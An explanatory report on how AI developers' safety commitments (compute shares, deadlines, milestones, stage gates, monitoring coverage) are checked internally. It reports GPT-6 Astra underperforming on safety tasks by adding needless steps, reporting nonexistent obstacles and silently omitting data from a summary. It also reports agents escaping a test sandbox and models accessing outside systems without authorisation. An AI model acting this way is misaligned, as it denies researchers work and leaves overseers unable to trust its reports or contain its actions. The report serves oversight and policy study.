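# Internal budget and programme monitoring for safety commitments at AI developers

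## What safety commitments promise and who inside a company checks them

Companies that build the most capable AI models promise to devote a certain amount of computing power, money or staff to preventing harm from their systems, to finish a piece of safety work by a certain date, or not to exceed a certain level of danger. A *safety commitment* is any such promise, whether the company made it to the public or only to its own staff. Internal monitoring means that someone inside the company compares what it spent, finished and achieved with what it promised.

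When a company promises resources for safety, somebody has to say a year later whether it delivered them. That person needs evidence and has to report to somebody who can act on the answer.

### Inputs, schedules and results

The simplest promises concern inputs, such as a share of computing power, a sum of money or a number of staff. The best-known is OpenAI's 2023 pledge to devote 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then to research on controlling AI far more capable than people.

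A safety commitment stated as a percentage means little unless it specifies the total. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, measured its own safety work during one week of July 2026, and Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports the results. Safety took about 6 percent of the computing power used for AI research and development, and about 12 percent of the part used for research driven by AI itself. If Anthropic had promised only "10 percent for safety", it would have met that target for the week by the second measure but not the first.

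Some safety commitments are promises to complete a task by a set date. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI (now part of SpaceX) signed an accord on AI safety. It was voluntary, though Trump called it "morally binding" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). The signatories first set dates on 3 December, when they met administration officials. By 31 December 2026 each company is to form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor the safety of its models, and to announce a plan for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. The wording is softer for the last item, a meeting of independent directors to review compliance, which the companies "will aim to" hold by the end of January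 (CNA, 2026, *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*).

Anyone can check whether a company has met a deadline, but the company may be able to meet it with little effort. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, pointed out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, so a company that signs a contract with an auditor on 30 December has kept its commitment.

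An older schedule promise has the same weakness. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, thirteen developers agreed to join Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind in publishing a *safety framework* by February 2025. A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which risks it tests for and what it will do when a result crosses a threshold. In *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) compared the early frameworks with practice in other dangerous industries and found no well-defined level of acceptable risk in them. A developer could therefore have met the February deadline without clearly defining how much risk it would accept.

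Promises about results are presumably the ones the public cares about most, and the September accord contains one. Each company promised to ensure that its models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). The companies had reason to single this out. Anthropic had reported four cases of Claude models entering outside systems without authorisation, and Meta and OpenAI had disclosed incidents of their own during testing, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. But the signatories attached no number to the promise, so it is unclear whether a single incident breaks it, or whether an incident that the company catches within minutes counts.

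Campos and colleagues describe a more exact promise. The company sets a risk tolerance, a level of danger it commits not to exceed, and translates it into pairs of measurable thresholds, one for what the model can do and one for how well the safeguards work. In their fictional example, once a model solves 60 percent of a set of hacking tasks, the developer must hold its security at a specified level to keep the risk of economic damage on the scale of $500 million under 1 percent a year. When they wrote in early 2025, no developer had set its tolerance explicitly in this way. The whole promise depends on linking a test score to a probability of damage, which they concede is hard to do.

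### Why compute matters as much as money

*Compute* is the processing capacity that a developer uses to train, study and run AI models. The usual unit is the chip-hour, one chip working for one hour. Chips differ in speed, so Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) converts them into equivalents of a single Nvidia model, the H100. OpenAI had the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025, give or take half a million. Cloud companies own nearly all of the chips that OpenAI and Anthropic use.

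Compute also accounts for most spending. Anthropic spent $7.33 billion on compute and infrastructure in 2025, out of $12.65 billion in operating expenses, according to Reuters' *Anthropic's IPO filings* (2026). It spent another $8.95 billion in the first half of 2026, according to the prospectus for its stock market listing, cited in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (2026).

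A safety budget in dollars is not enough, because dollars do not buy chips quickly. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) reports that Anthropic purchases computing capacity 12 to 18 months ahead and told investors that customers want more of it than the company has. A safety team that receives an extra $50 million in March may find no free chips to spend it on until the following year, which would delay its experiments.

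A promise to hire safety staff also achieves less if nobody has set aside compute for them. Tadepalli (2026) points out in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* that researchers without compute cannot find out which of their ideas work. His formula makes progress in AI software proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45, so a team that doubles its headcount but keeps the same chips makes about 1.46 times the progress (2^0.55 ≈ 1.46). The exponents may not carry over to safety research, some of which depends more on human expertise than on chips, a point Anthropic makes about its own figures.

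A developer uses its chips mainly to serve customers, to run *capability research* (which makes models more able), and to run safety work. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, builds an economic model of this division. The model starts from the constraint that, with a given stock of chips, more compute for safety has to come from customers or from capability research.

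Tom's Hardware estimated from Anthropic's prospectus that serving paying customers took at most 27 percent of the company's compute spending in the first half of 2026, while training, research and internal use took at least 66 percent. Free public access accounts for the rest. Safety work is part of the 66 percent. If the 6 percent from that July week applied to all of it, safety would be about 4 percent of the company's compute, though the two figures cover different periods and may not define research in the same way. Anthropic describes its compute as "a single, shared resource across all workloads" and does not disclose how it decides the split.

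Some compute could be counted either as safety spending or as part of training a model responsibly. OpenAI's new safety monitoring, for example, adds about 20 percent to the compute used by the work it covers, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*. Someone has to decide how to classify those chip-hours, and a company that is short of its safety target has a clear reason to count them as safety spending.

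### Who decides and who checks

The chief executive settles the largest trade-offs, such as whether to delay a release for more testing. Research leads decide most of the rest because they allocate the chips. At OpenAI, much of this falls to Mark Chen, the chief research officer. Core Memory's *How OpenAI Shapes Its Research And What's Next* (2025), a podcast interview, describes him as helping to decide which ideas get compute in a lab of 500 people and ranking some 300 internal projects. Core Memory's write-up describes employees begging him for more chips. Any share of compute promised to safety is subject to this process every week, so a research lead could break the promise without deciding to, by ranking safety projects too low to receive that share.

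Finance staff pay the cloud bills and keep the accounts, sorting spending into the categories that investors expect. At Anthropic, the main categories are the cost of serving customers, research and development, and sales and marketing. A safety experiment and a training run for the next product can both count as research and development, so the finance department may know exactly how much the company paid for chips but have little idea what they were used for.

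Safety teams test models for dangerous abilities, build safeguards and study how to make models behave as intended. They are best placed to notice when promised resources don't arrive, but they have few people. Olson (2026), in the opinion column *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, roughly estimates that the people working on AI safety might fit on one transatlantic flight. Safety teams also depend on the research leads for next quarter's chips, which makes complaining risky. Campos and colleagues recommend that developers also appoint a chief risk officer, a senior executive who tracks risks and challenges management's decisions but does not make risk decisions. Without one, they expect deadlines and performance targets to take priority over managing risk.

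Campos and colleagues describe the board of directors as the only body that oversees senior management's decisions. Boards do much of their detailed work through *board committees*, small groups of directors responsible for one subject, such as audit, pay or risk. Under the September accord, each company is to designate a committee of independent directors to receive reports from the teams running the safety controls and from internal and external auditors. Internal auditors are employees who test the company's controls and report directly to the board. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) explain in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* that signatories of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI must also assign responsibility for assessing how well they manage serious risks, and must report the results to the board or its equivalent. Companies may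 choose who does the assessing.

### What a check needs

A company can fill all of these posts and still be unable to tell whether it kept a promise. Monitoring needs a written baseline, a record of what happened, a comparison between them, and someone with the power to act on a gap. Campos and colleagues propose a risk management scheme that has all four. The developer sets its thresholds before the main training run. It keeps a risk register, a running document that lists every risk with its owner, its safeguards and a plan with timelines and resources. Staff repeatedly test the model and the safeguards against the thresholds. If the safeguards fall short, development stops until they improve. Monitoring a budget or a deadline requires the same four parts.

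In an invented example, a developer called Harrow promises in January to give 10 percent of its research compute to safety over the year. It expects its research to use 100 million chip-hours. In July a new data centre opens, and research grows much faster than planned.

| Period | All research (million chip-hours) | Safety (million chip-hours) | Safety share |
|---|---|---|---|
| January to June | 50 | 6.5 | 13% |
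| July to December | 110 | 4.5 | 4% |
| Whole year | 160 | 11 | 7% |

If Harrow promised 10 percent of the research it actually did, it owed 16 million chip-hours and fell 5 million short. That answer is clear, but a small change could make it unclear.

Suppose Harrow never wrote down which total it meant. Its press office divides 11 million by the planned 100 million and announces 11 percent. A critic divides 11 million by 160 million and gets about 7 percent. Neither has made a mistake, and more evidence would not settle which figure is right.

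Or suppose the baseline is clear but Harrow's logs show only which team ran each job, not what the job was for. Perhaps 3 million of the safety teams' hours went on a content filter that a large customer wanted, and perhaps the capability teams spent 4 million hours testing models for dangerous abilities. Depending on which of these hours count as safety work, safety used between 8 and 15 million hours, or 5 to 9 percent of the total. Harrow misses its target anywhere in that range, but if it had promised 8 percent, nobody could tell from the logs whether it had kept its promise.

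Good logs help only if someone has the job of comparing them with the promise. At the end of June, Harrow's safety share is 13 percent and everyone relaxes. A comparison in October would have caught the later decline while Harrow still had chips it could move to safety work. Without that comparison, Harrow's managers can truthfully say in January that they know of no shortfall.

Suppose an analyst in the finance department has the baseline and the logs, and her job is to check them. In October she finds a gap and reports it to the head of research, who has given the new data centre to the next model and would have to take chips back from it. He suggests that the definition of safety work was always too narrow. If she has nobody else to tell, other work in the logs may be relabelled as safety work by January. The promise is then about as hard to check as it was with no record, because the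 person who missed the target decides what counts towards it.

People who accept all this still disagree about how to arrange it, and they take roughly four positions. Some want developers to reserve a fixed share of resources for safety. For example, ptd (2026), in *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points*, proposes a quarter of compute once models reach a set score on a capability index. Others want companies to monitor their own programmes by milestones and results. A third group favours independent overseers inside the company. A fourth favours outsiders who check the company's internal records, such as the log of every computing job that Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, want developers to keep. The choice between these positions depends on four disputed questions: whether anyone can measure safety spending, whether companies have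 kept their promises so far, whether internal overseers can resist management, and how much commercial incentives differ between developers.

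## The case for reserving a fixed share of resources for safety

The simplest of the four positions is that a developer should state its total resources, promise a fixed share to safety, and measure how much safety work actually receives. People who favour this worry that safety work competes every week with work that has a customer or a launch date, and that it will usually lose unless someone has settled its share in advance. They need not believe that chips alone make a model safe.

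A reserved share lets the research lead choose among safety projects instead of weighing each one against a product. It also lets the safety team plan. Companies buy chips at least a year ahead, so a team that knows its share for next year can hire people for experiments it will have the chips to run.

Counting inputs also reveals a shortfall in chip-hours within weeks, whereas it may take years to learn whether a line of safety research worked, and the evidence that it failed could be an accident. Counting takes less judgement than checking results, which requires turning a test score into a probability of damage. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, a 2026 set of proposals from a forecasting group, makes a similar point about regulation. A compute rule treats every leading company alike, and breaches are "black-and-white" enough that corrupt officials who ignore one are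 easier to catch than an assessor who is lenient about a company's risk estimate, since the assessor can always call that a judgement.

### How large a share

In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2023), Bengio, Hinton and colleagues called on large technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research and development budgets on safety and ethical use. *Science* published the final version in May 2024. They cited estimates that only 1 to 3 percent of AI publications concerned safety. They argued that researchers had to work on safety problems directly because training bigger models would not solve them, and that more work might well make progress because so little had been done. They also thought that preparing too early would do far less harm than being unprepared.

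This is a good argument for spending much more than companies did, but not for choosing a third over a fifth or a half. Their only explanation for the number is that it is comparable to what companies spend on capabilities. Their list of eligible work is also broad. It includes reducing bias and defending society against AI-enabled attacks, so a company could reach a third while doing little research on how to control its models.

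The AI Futures Project wants US regulators to set two minimums for how leading AI companies use their compute. Once AI can fully automate software engineering, which the group calls the Automated Coder milestone, each company would have to use at least 70 percent of its compute to serve outside customers and at least 25 percent for safety research. That leaves at most 5 percent for making models more capable. The safety minimum would start at around 5 percent, low enough that little would go wrong if companies used all of it to improve capabilities instead, and would rise once the rules seemed to work. The group recommends trying out a safety minimum of 5 to 20 percent before the Automated Coder milestone.

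In November 2026 ptd proposed a milder rule on the forum LessWrong, hoping companies might accept it. Companies would give 25 percent of their compute to safety by the time models score 205 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test results into one number, and more after that. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scores 169. According to Epoch AI, the leading score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. At that pace, going from 169 to 205 would take about two and a half years.

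The trigger comes late. ptd cites a forecast that AI will surpass top human experts at nearly all cognitive work at about 210 points, only four months after 205 at the recent pace. ptd concedes that asking for 25 percent at that stage "seems like a bad joke" compared with stricter plans, but argues that it is feasible and would set a precedent.

The 25 percent figure comes from nuclear power. ptd gives 20 to 30 percent as a lower bound on the safety share of a nuclear plant's capital costs, and takes the midpoint. That share was not set in advance. It resulted from regulators specifying what a plant must withstand and engineers designing equipment to meet those requirements. No comparable design exists for controlling very capable AI, so its cost can't be calculated in the same way. Nuclear safety spending also pays for equipment that protects a single plant, which is closer to an AI company's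 monitoring and security than to its safety research. The comparison does suggest that a dangerous industry can spend about a quarter of its capital costs on safety and still build things, but it is little help in estimating how much AI needs.

The choice of 205 seems to rest on another comparison with nuclear power. ptd puts the damage from the Chernobyl disaster at $700 billion and that from the worst AI attack so far, a 2026 hack of the Binance cryptocurrency exchange, at roughly $3 billion to $6 billion. ptd then assumes that danger doubles with every five points on the index. Getting from the hack to Chernobyl takes about seven or eight doublings, or 34 to 39 points. Adding those to 169 gives 203 to 208. ptd calls the doubling assumption heavily simplified. The assumption uses the rate at which the length of tasks that AI can complete used to double, and there is no obvious reason why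 damage should grow at the same rate.

These proposals reserve shares of different totals, which makes them hard to compare. Bengio and colleagues ask for a third of research budgets, while the AI Futures Project asks for a quarter of all compute. Anthropic uses 66 percent of its compute for research, training and internal use, and a third of that is 22 percent of the total. For a company like that, the two demands are nearly the same size, leaving salaries aside. But the first permits two chip-hours of other research for every chip-hour of safety work, while the second permits only a fifth of a chip-hour.

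### Where the extra compute would come from

Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, built his model to work out whether extra safety compute should come from customers or from capability research. He published it in October 2026 and revised it in November. The model covers a lab during the 18 months between the Automated Coder milestone and AI that dominates top human experts. The lab divides all its compute among capability research, safety research and customers, with shares of 50, 5 and 45 percent in the reference case.

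Total compute doubles every six months, so a constant share of it is a growing number of chips. OpenAI's 2023 promise was for a share of the chips it had already secured, so the amount promised does not grow.

The lab's models improve at a pace proportional to the square root of the compute used for capability research, and more capable models do research faster. If the lab halves the share of compute it gives to capability research, the pace falls to about 71 percent of what it would have been at the same date and capability. Because compute keeps growing, the lab finishes only 4.1 months later than it otherwise would.

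Safety research builds up a stock of knowledge, S, which lowers the danger at every later date:

hazard = (h + k × pace of progress) × e^(−S)

Here h is the monthly risk of operating a model at a given level of capability, and k is the risk of each step to a stronger model. Each time the lab adds 0.69 to S, it halves all later hazard. At the reference share of 5 percent, adding that much takes about eight months.

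More safety compute speeds up learning, but with diminishing returns. Learning is proportional to ½ + ½√(s/0.05), where s is the safety share of compute. The first term represents what the lab learns without dedicated compute, for example by studying models already in use. Doubling the safety share from 5 to 10 percent therefore raises learning by only about a fifth.

Catastrophe here means permanently losing control of AI. Gan calculates its probability as 1 − e^(−H), where H is the hazard added up over the period. In the reference case H is 1.39, which gives a probability of 75 percent.

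A regulator then minimises this probability while limiting how much customers lose. In the main version, customers can lose at most 11.5 percent of the value of the services they would have received during the 18 months, or about two months' worth. Gan compares two ways of using that allowance.

Taking compute for safety from customers reduces their services immediately but doesn't delay new models. Taking it from capability research slows progress, which gives safety knowledge more time to accumulate before each more dangerous model arrives, but also exposes the lab to the danger at each level for longer. On balance, a percentage point of compute taken from capability research reduces hazard by 25 percent more than a point taken from customers. However, it also makes customers wait longer for better models and for the chips that capability research will release when it finishes.

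Whether to take safety compute from customers or from capability research depends on the share of all compute that customers can use after the 18 months. If that share is above 63.5 percent, delay hurts customers a lot, and taking safety compute from them now does less harm. Below 63.5 percent, taking some from capability research does less harm.

This threshold depends heavily on how services are valued. Gan values them by the square root of their quantity. If returns diminish faster (the fourth root), the threshold rises to 240 percent. Customers cannot use more than 100 percent of the compute, so the compute for safety should always come from capability research. If returns diminish more slowly (the three-quarter power), the threshold falls to 43 percent, and the compute should come from customers even in Gan's case where they can use no more than their original 45 percent.

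The answer also changes if capability research starts with more than 64 percent of compute. Gan concludes that at Anthropic, capability research should give up the compute, because paying customers use so little of the company's total. However, the remainder he counts after paying customers includes free users and some safety work.

In the main version, timing matters more than the source. The three plans below the first row all take the same amount from customers and leave capability research at 50 percent.

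| Plan | Safety share of compute | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Reference case | 5% throughout | 75% |
| Constant share | 14.8% throughout | 58% |
| Two stages | 25.8%, then 5% | 52% |
| Twelve stages | Over a third at first, falling to 5% | 51% |

The earlier a lab gains safety knowledge, the more months that knowledge protects. Taking compute from customers also sacrifices little early on, because the lab has fewer chips then and weaker models to run on them. If the twelve-stage plan can also cut capability research, the probability falls by less than one more percentage point.

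These probabilities are hypothetical, not estimates. Gan took the 75 percent from an example the AI Futures Project made up to illustrate its proposals. In the same example, the risk is 40 percent if outside assessors limit the risk each company may run. Gan treats the 40 percent as the effect of an initial one-year pause and sets the productivity of safety research so that the model reproduces it.

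So the model assumes that safety research works fairly well. If the pause brought the risk down only to 50 percent, the twelve-stage plan would leave it at 58 percent instead of 51. If the starting risk is 25 percent and the pause cuts hazard in the same proportion, the plan lowers the risk to 14 percent. Gan also assumes that the danger ends after 18 months. When he tests what happens if it continues, a constant-share plan leaves the risk at 99 percent.

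The argument about timing still holds despite these doubts, and it counts against a fixed share. For the same loss to customers, the constant share does nearly seven points worse than one that starts high and falls.

### Too low, too high or badly spent

A safety minimum does not limit how a lab uses the rest of its compute. Suppose a lab with 100 units of compute raises its safety share from 5 to 25 percent and takes the whole increase from the compute that serves customers. Capability research keeps its 50 units, which grow to 100 after six months at the rate Gan assumes. The lab has kept its promise but is still developing dangerous models as fast as before.

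Dean and Larsen therefore want to limit capability research directly. They estimate that capping it at 15 percent of compute from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly accelerates its own development, by about a year. They think this is most likely too little to prevent an AI takeover. If they are right, a 25 percent safety minimum, which leaves up to 75 percent for capability research, looks far too weak unless safety research turns out to be very productive.

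The AI Futures Project objects to constant shares for a different reason. It argues that limiting capability research to a constant percentage gains most of the extra time while models are still fairly weak. The group would rather slow down late, when the danger is greater and smarter AI can help with safety research, whereas Gan's plans put safety compute early.

The two disagree about how useful early safety work is, though they don't quite contradict each other, since one concerns the pace of capability research and the other the timing of safety work. In Gan's main version, what researchers learn from weak models keeps its full value for strong ones, and smarter AI doesn't make safety research more productive. He calculates that the safety share should grow relative to the customers' share only if that productivity rose more than threefold over the 18 months. The AI Futures Project gives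 no figure, so it is hard to tell whether it expects a rise that large.

Someone who prefers a fixed share can reply that a company has to commit before it knows how productive safety research will be. Gan tested this by comparing a constant share chosen without that knowledge with the best constant share chosen with it. In the main version, the difference was at most 0.15 points if safety work did not also advance capabilities. If it did, the difference could reach 5.9 points, because the company could have supported more safety work than it had promised. These results support committing to a share early, but a constant share still does worse than one that starts high.

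A fixed share could also be too high. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues recommend that companies move resources away from the riskiest research only after crossing a threshold at which automated AI research is likely to pose severe risks. They are not certain that deliberately slowing AI is worth the drawbacks. If the risks stay small, a quarter of compute is a large amount to withhold from customers and useful research. The best reply is probably Bengio and colleagues' point about preparing early. A company that waits for the threshold will have to find staff and research ideas when it most needs results.

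Another risk is that a company will put the right amount of resources into the wrong work. Harrow, an invented developer, ended its year 5 million chip-hours short of its promise. If it had noticed in December, it could have made up the difference by rerunning old safety tests on its largest model, which would have met the target without teaching anyone anything.

Real projects are harder to judge because many serve both safety and capabilities. Training a model to follow instructions more reliably can make it both safer and easier to sell. In modelling its own proposal, the AI Futures Project assumes that the 25 percent of resources reserved for safety would advance capabilities as much as another 5 percent spent on capability research.

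Its remedy is to make companies publish the results and most of the code from work done on the reserved compute. A company that used that compute for capability research would then pay the full cost and share the benefit with its competitors. However, a company might keep its best models and methods out of safety experiments to avoid revealing them, which would make the experiments less relevant. The group would allow some exceptions, such as code that reveals a model's design, and let auditors approve others.

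Dean and Larsen use a stricter rule and count work with any capability benefit as capability research. Under that rule a company gains little by relabelling capability research as safety work, but it gets no credit for research that makes models both safer and more useful.

### Whether safety research can use more compute

Reserving a large share of compute for safety achieves little if researchers cannot use it. There seems to be no direct measurement of how much more compute safety research could use. Compute alone does not supply the dedicated research and engineering, or in some cases perhaps the leaps of progress, that Bengio and colleagues said safety problems need. They also said they did not know whether technical work could solve these problems in time.

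The available formulas suggest that adding resources to safety research brings diminishing returns. In Gan's model, raising the safety share from 5 to 25 percent speeds up learning by 62 percent. If Tadepalli's formula for progress in AI software is applied to safety research, it implies that a team with five times the compute and the same staff would make about twice the progress. However, Gan assumed the shape of his curve, and Tadepalli's exponents describe AI software development rather than safety research.

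Advocates have some answers. The AI Futures Project points out that some safety research needs a lot of compute, as does monitoring models while they run. Its proposal would also let companies meet the minimum by donating compute to outside safety nonprofits, so the number of safety researchers at a company need not limit how much compute goes to safety. As AI systems do more of the research, companies can also use compute for work that would otherwise require more staff, though people still have to choose the questions and check the answers.

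Monitoring could use almost any amount of compute, since a company can always check more of what its models do or check it with a larger model. That makes a 25 percent target much easier to reach, but a company could then meet it by running the safeguards it already has, without the increase in research budget that Bengio and colleagues wanted.

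## The case for companies monitoring their own programmes by milestones and results

A company can give a quarter of its compute to safety and still fail to finish the safeguards its next model needs. For this reason, supporters of self-monitoring want each developer to write down what its safety work should achieve and by when, track its own progress, and publish enough for others to judge the results.

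Developers know their own work best. An outsider can count chip-hours, but only someone close to a project can tell whether a newly installed monitoring tool catches anything.

Plans also have to change as models change. Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap (2026), a public list of dated safety goals, set a deadline of 15 May 2026 for the first phase of some "moonshot" security research. Ten days before the deadline, Anthropic moved it to 30 September because it had decided to put the resources into a long list of ordinary security improvements, which it expected to do more for safety. After early discussions, it also doubted that isolated networks, one of the ideas under study, would be feasible within a year or two. If Anthropic judged this correctly, a rule holding it to the original plan would have made its models less secure.

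OpenAI had to change course faster, in response to events that a safety budget drawn up in January 2026 could hardly have provided for. In July it disclosed that AI agents in an internal hacking test had escaped their restricted environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published in August, added that its Astra model might have reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability in the company's safety framework. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. It kept its largest planned run on hold for longer, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026).

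Finally, safety work is meant to reduce risk, and money is only a means to that end. Fixing one badly configured network might prevent more harm than a year of expensive experiments.

A company free to change its plans can use that freedom to excuse work it never did. The case for self-monitoring therefore depends on whether anyone can tell a sensible change of plan from a failure.

### Comparing progress with the schedule and the budget

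Managers of large engineering projects often use a method called *earned value*. Before the project starts, they assign a budget to each piece of work. Later they add up the budgets of the finished pieces and compare the total with the schedule and with the money spent.

Suppose Harrow, the invented developer, has a 12-month, $40 million programme to monitor what its AI agents do. It planned to do three things by the end of month six: collect logs from all its computers ($8 million), build detectors to search the logs ($6 million), and hire and train a team to review the alerts ($6 million). At that point, it has spent $18 million and finished collecting the logs and building the detectors, but has not started on the review team.

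| Measure | Definition | Harrow at month six |
|---|---|---|
| Planned value | Budgeted cost of the work due by now | $20 million |
| Earned value | Budgeted cost of the work finished by now | $14 million |
| Actual cost | Money spent on the finished work | $18 million |
| Schedule index | Earned value ÷ planned value | 0.70 |
| Cost index | Earned value ÷ actual cost | 0.78 |
| Projected total cost | Whole budget ÷ cost index | About $51 million |

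Harrow has done 70 percent of the work it had planned to do by now, and each dollar spent has bought 78 cents' worth of work. The remaining work has a budget of $26 million. If it overruns at the same rate, it will cost about $33 million, which brings the total to $51 million. A finance department that looked only at spending would report that the programme was $2 million under budget.

The projection depends on the assumption that the overrun will continue. If the detectors were expensive because of a one-off mistake, the rest may cost what Harrow budgeted, which would bring the total to $44 million. Someone who knows the project has to judge which is more likely.

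Earned value also measures completed work, which can be a poor guide to risk. Harrow's earned value is $14 million, but it has no review team to read its detectors' alerts, so its agents are probably about as dangerous as they were in January.

### Work that only looks finished

Someone also has to check that work reported as finished is actually finished. This has become harder now that AI models do much of the work, as OpenAI found with Astra. Zvi's *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks* quotes at length from the report OpenAI published on 4 November 2026. OpenAI's researchers had noticed Astra adding needless preliminary steps to safety work, abandoning solutions that worked and reporting obstacles that did not exist. A project on evaluating sabotage by AI models made no progress for days, until the researcher switched to a different model.

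OpenAI then tested the model on pairs of coding tasks, as the Chinese technology site IT之家 describes in *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为*. The code in each pair was technically identical, but OpenAI changed the names, comments and documentation so that one version looked like safety research and the other like capability research. It graded the model against a list of items the model could not see. Astra completed about 10 percent of the items when the work looked like safety research and about 16 percent when it looked like capability research. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed essentially no gap.

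Open refusals explain little of the gap, which was still 5 percentage points without them. It was 4.7 points after OpenAI also removed the runs in which Astra's written reasoning contained a decision to withhold help. The gap shrank to 0.75 points only when OpenAI removed every run with even a passing ethical doubt. OpenAI found no evidence that Astra was strategically obstructing safety research, and it considers excessive caution the simplest explanation. An instruction to be careful increased the gap by half.

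Spending figures would not have shown any of this. On these tasks, Astra did about five-eighths as much when the work looked like safety research as when it looked like capability research. If that ratio held for all of a company's research, spending 10 percent of the budget on safety would produce about as much finished work as spending 6 percent on capability research.

The ratio comes from one model and one set of tasks, which is too little evidence to apply it to a whole budget. In employees' everyday use of Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, Astra's reasoning contained a decision to silently withhold help in only 0.25 percent of safety requests, compared with 0.11 percent of capability requests. OpenAI suggests the true rate of underperformance may be higher, because most of the gap in the test came from runs where the written reasoning contained no such decision.

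The episode supports the view that developers should judge safety work by results. OpenAI's researchers noticed the problem because their projects stalled, whereas an outsider counting chip-hours would have found that safety work received its full share.

But it also counts against milestones that rely on a progress report. In one case, a researcher asked Astra to export data that included a grading model's reasoning. Astra left the reasoning out and decided not to mention this in its summary. A manager who read the summary would have credited the task in full. In most of the sessions where researchers had noticed the behaviour, OpenAI's automatic monitors did not flag it as misalignment. The hidden list of items did better because it tested the work itself, and Astra could not tailor its output to the list.

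### Milestones for research

Unlike engineers who collect logs, researchers often do not know in advance what the finished product will look like. Suppose Harrow also budgets $5 million to find out whether it can catch a model lying by studying the model's internal activity. The team spends the money and concludes that the method does not work. Harrow still has no detector, but the result is useful because the company might otherwise have relied on a bad one.

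If the milestone was "test the method", the team has earned $5 million and would have earned it whatever it found, so Harrow can learn little more from earned value than that the team ran its experiments. If the milestone was "build a working detector", the team has earned nothing. An honest negative result then counts as failure, which gives the team a reason to oversell a weak detector.

Giving credit for partly finished work is also a problem. A research team can believe for months that it is 80 percent finished, because nobody knows how much work is left. Managers can avoid this guesswork by giving no credit until a task is complete, but then a programme of long research tasks seems to achieve nothing for most of the year.

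Written completion criteria help if the company sets them before the work starts and could fail to meet them. One of Anthropic's goals was to find, by 1 January 2027, a way of attacking its own safeguards that beat the combined efforts of the hundreds of people in its bug bounty, which pays outsiders to find weaknesses. *Previous goals* (2026), Anthropic's archive of former roadmap goals, lists this one as completed on 6 October 2026, almost three months early. Anthropic itself decided that it had succeeded, but the goal specified a comparison that its method could have failed.

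The moonshot goal was vaguer. In an update on 19 October, Anthropic (2026) wrote that it had "broadly achieved the substantive components" of the first goal and had built a prototype of its main systems under extreme security. A reader might wonder which components it had not achieved and who decided which ones were substantive.

A company can also meet a precise criterion that has little to do with risk. Anthropic set a public goal of writing an internal report on how better data retention rules could improve its safeguards, and finished the report on 29 March 2026. In May it decided not to set a follow-up goal, saying that it had a major project under way and that other internal processes would keep the project moving. The improvement that the report was meant to support therefore has no public deadline.

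### Stage gates

Missing a milestone may have no consequences for a company. A *stage gate* adds one, because the project has to stop there until someone reviews the evidence and allows it to continue.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, describes three stages in the life of a model. OpenAI first trains and tests the model in sealed-off environments, then lets employees use it for practical work, and finally releases it. At each stage it evaluates both the model and the safeguards, and it requires a safety review before the model can advance. During training, when OpenAI knows least about how the model will behave, it relies mostly on containment and monitoring. As the model gains wider access, OpenAI must rely more on the model's own good behaviour and on controls built into the surrounding system.

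Late safety work at a gate delays the model, so a research lead who wants the model out has a reason to give the safety team the chips it needs. Anthropic believes its original policy had this effect. In a post explaining why it rewrote the policy in February, Anthropic (2026) says that making safeguards a condition of launching new models pushed it to develop better filters against help with chemical and biological weapons.

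A gate also puts pressure on reviewers, because a strict decision delays a product, which is a good reason to write the criteria before the results are known. OpenAI reports that it has held back models, including GPT-6.1 Astra, when it needed more time to meet its safety standards, so its gates do sometimes delay releases.

### Indicators between the gates

Between reviews of a model, which may be months apart, a company can track a few numbers to see whether its safeguards are working. One is *monitoring coverage*, the share of AI activity that the company's monitors inspect. Like a safety share, it means little unless the company states the total it is measured against.

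OpenAI's announcements show how hard it is to compare monitoring coverage over time. In August, according to Help Net Security, the company required monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involved tools, for models at least as capable as Sol. The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments* reports that by the end of October the system covered every reinforcement learning run and evaluation for models at least as capable as Astra, all internal Codex traffic, and "most workloads" for models more capable than GPT-5.5 Thinking. Coverage has probably grown a great deal, but outsiders can't work out a trend because each statement concerns a different set of models and activities. A single percentage with a fixed definition would be more useful.

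*Review delay* is the time between a suspicious event and a person looking at it. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of a concern surfacing. For the most serious alerts, it expects staff to pause the activity if they cannot confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

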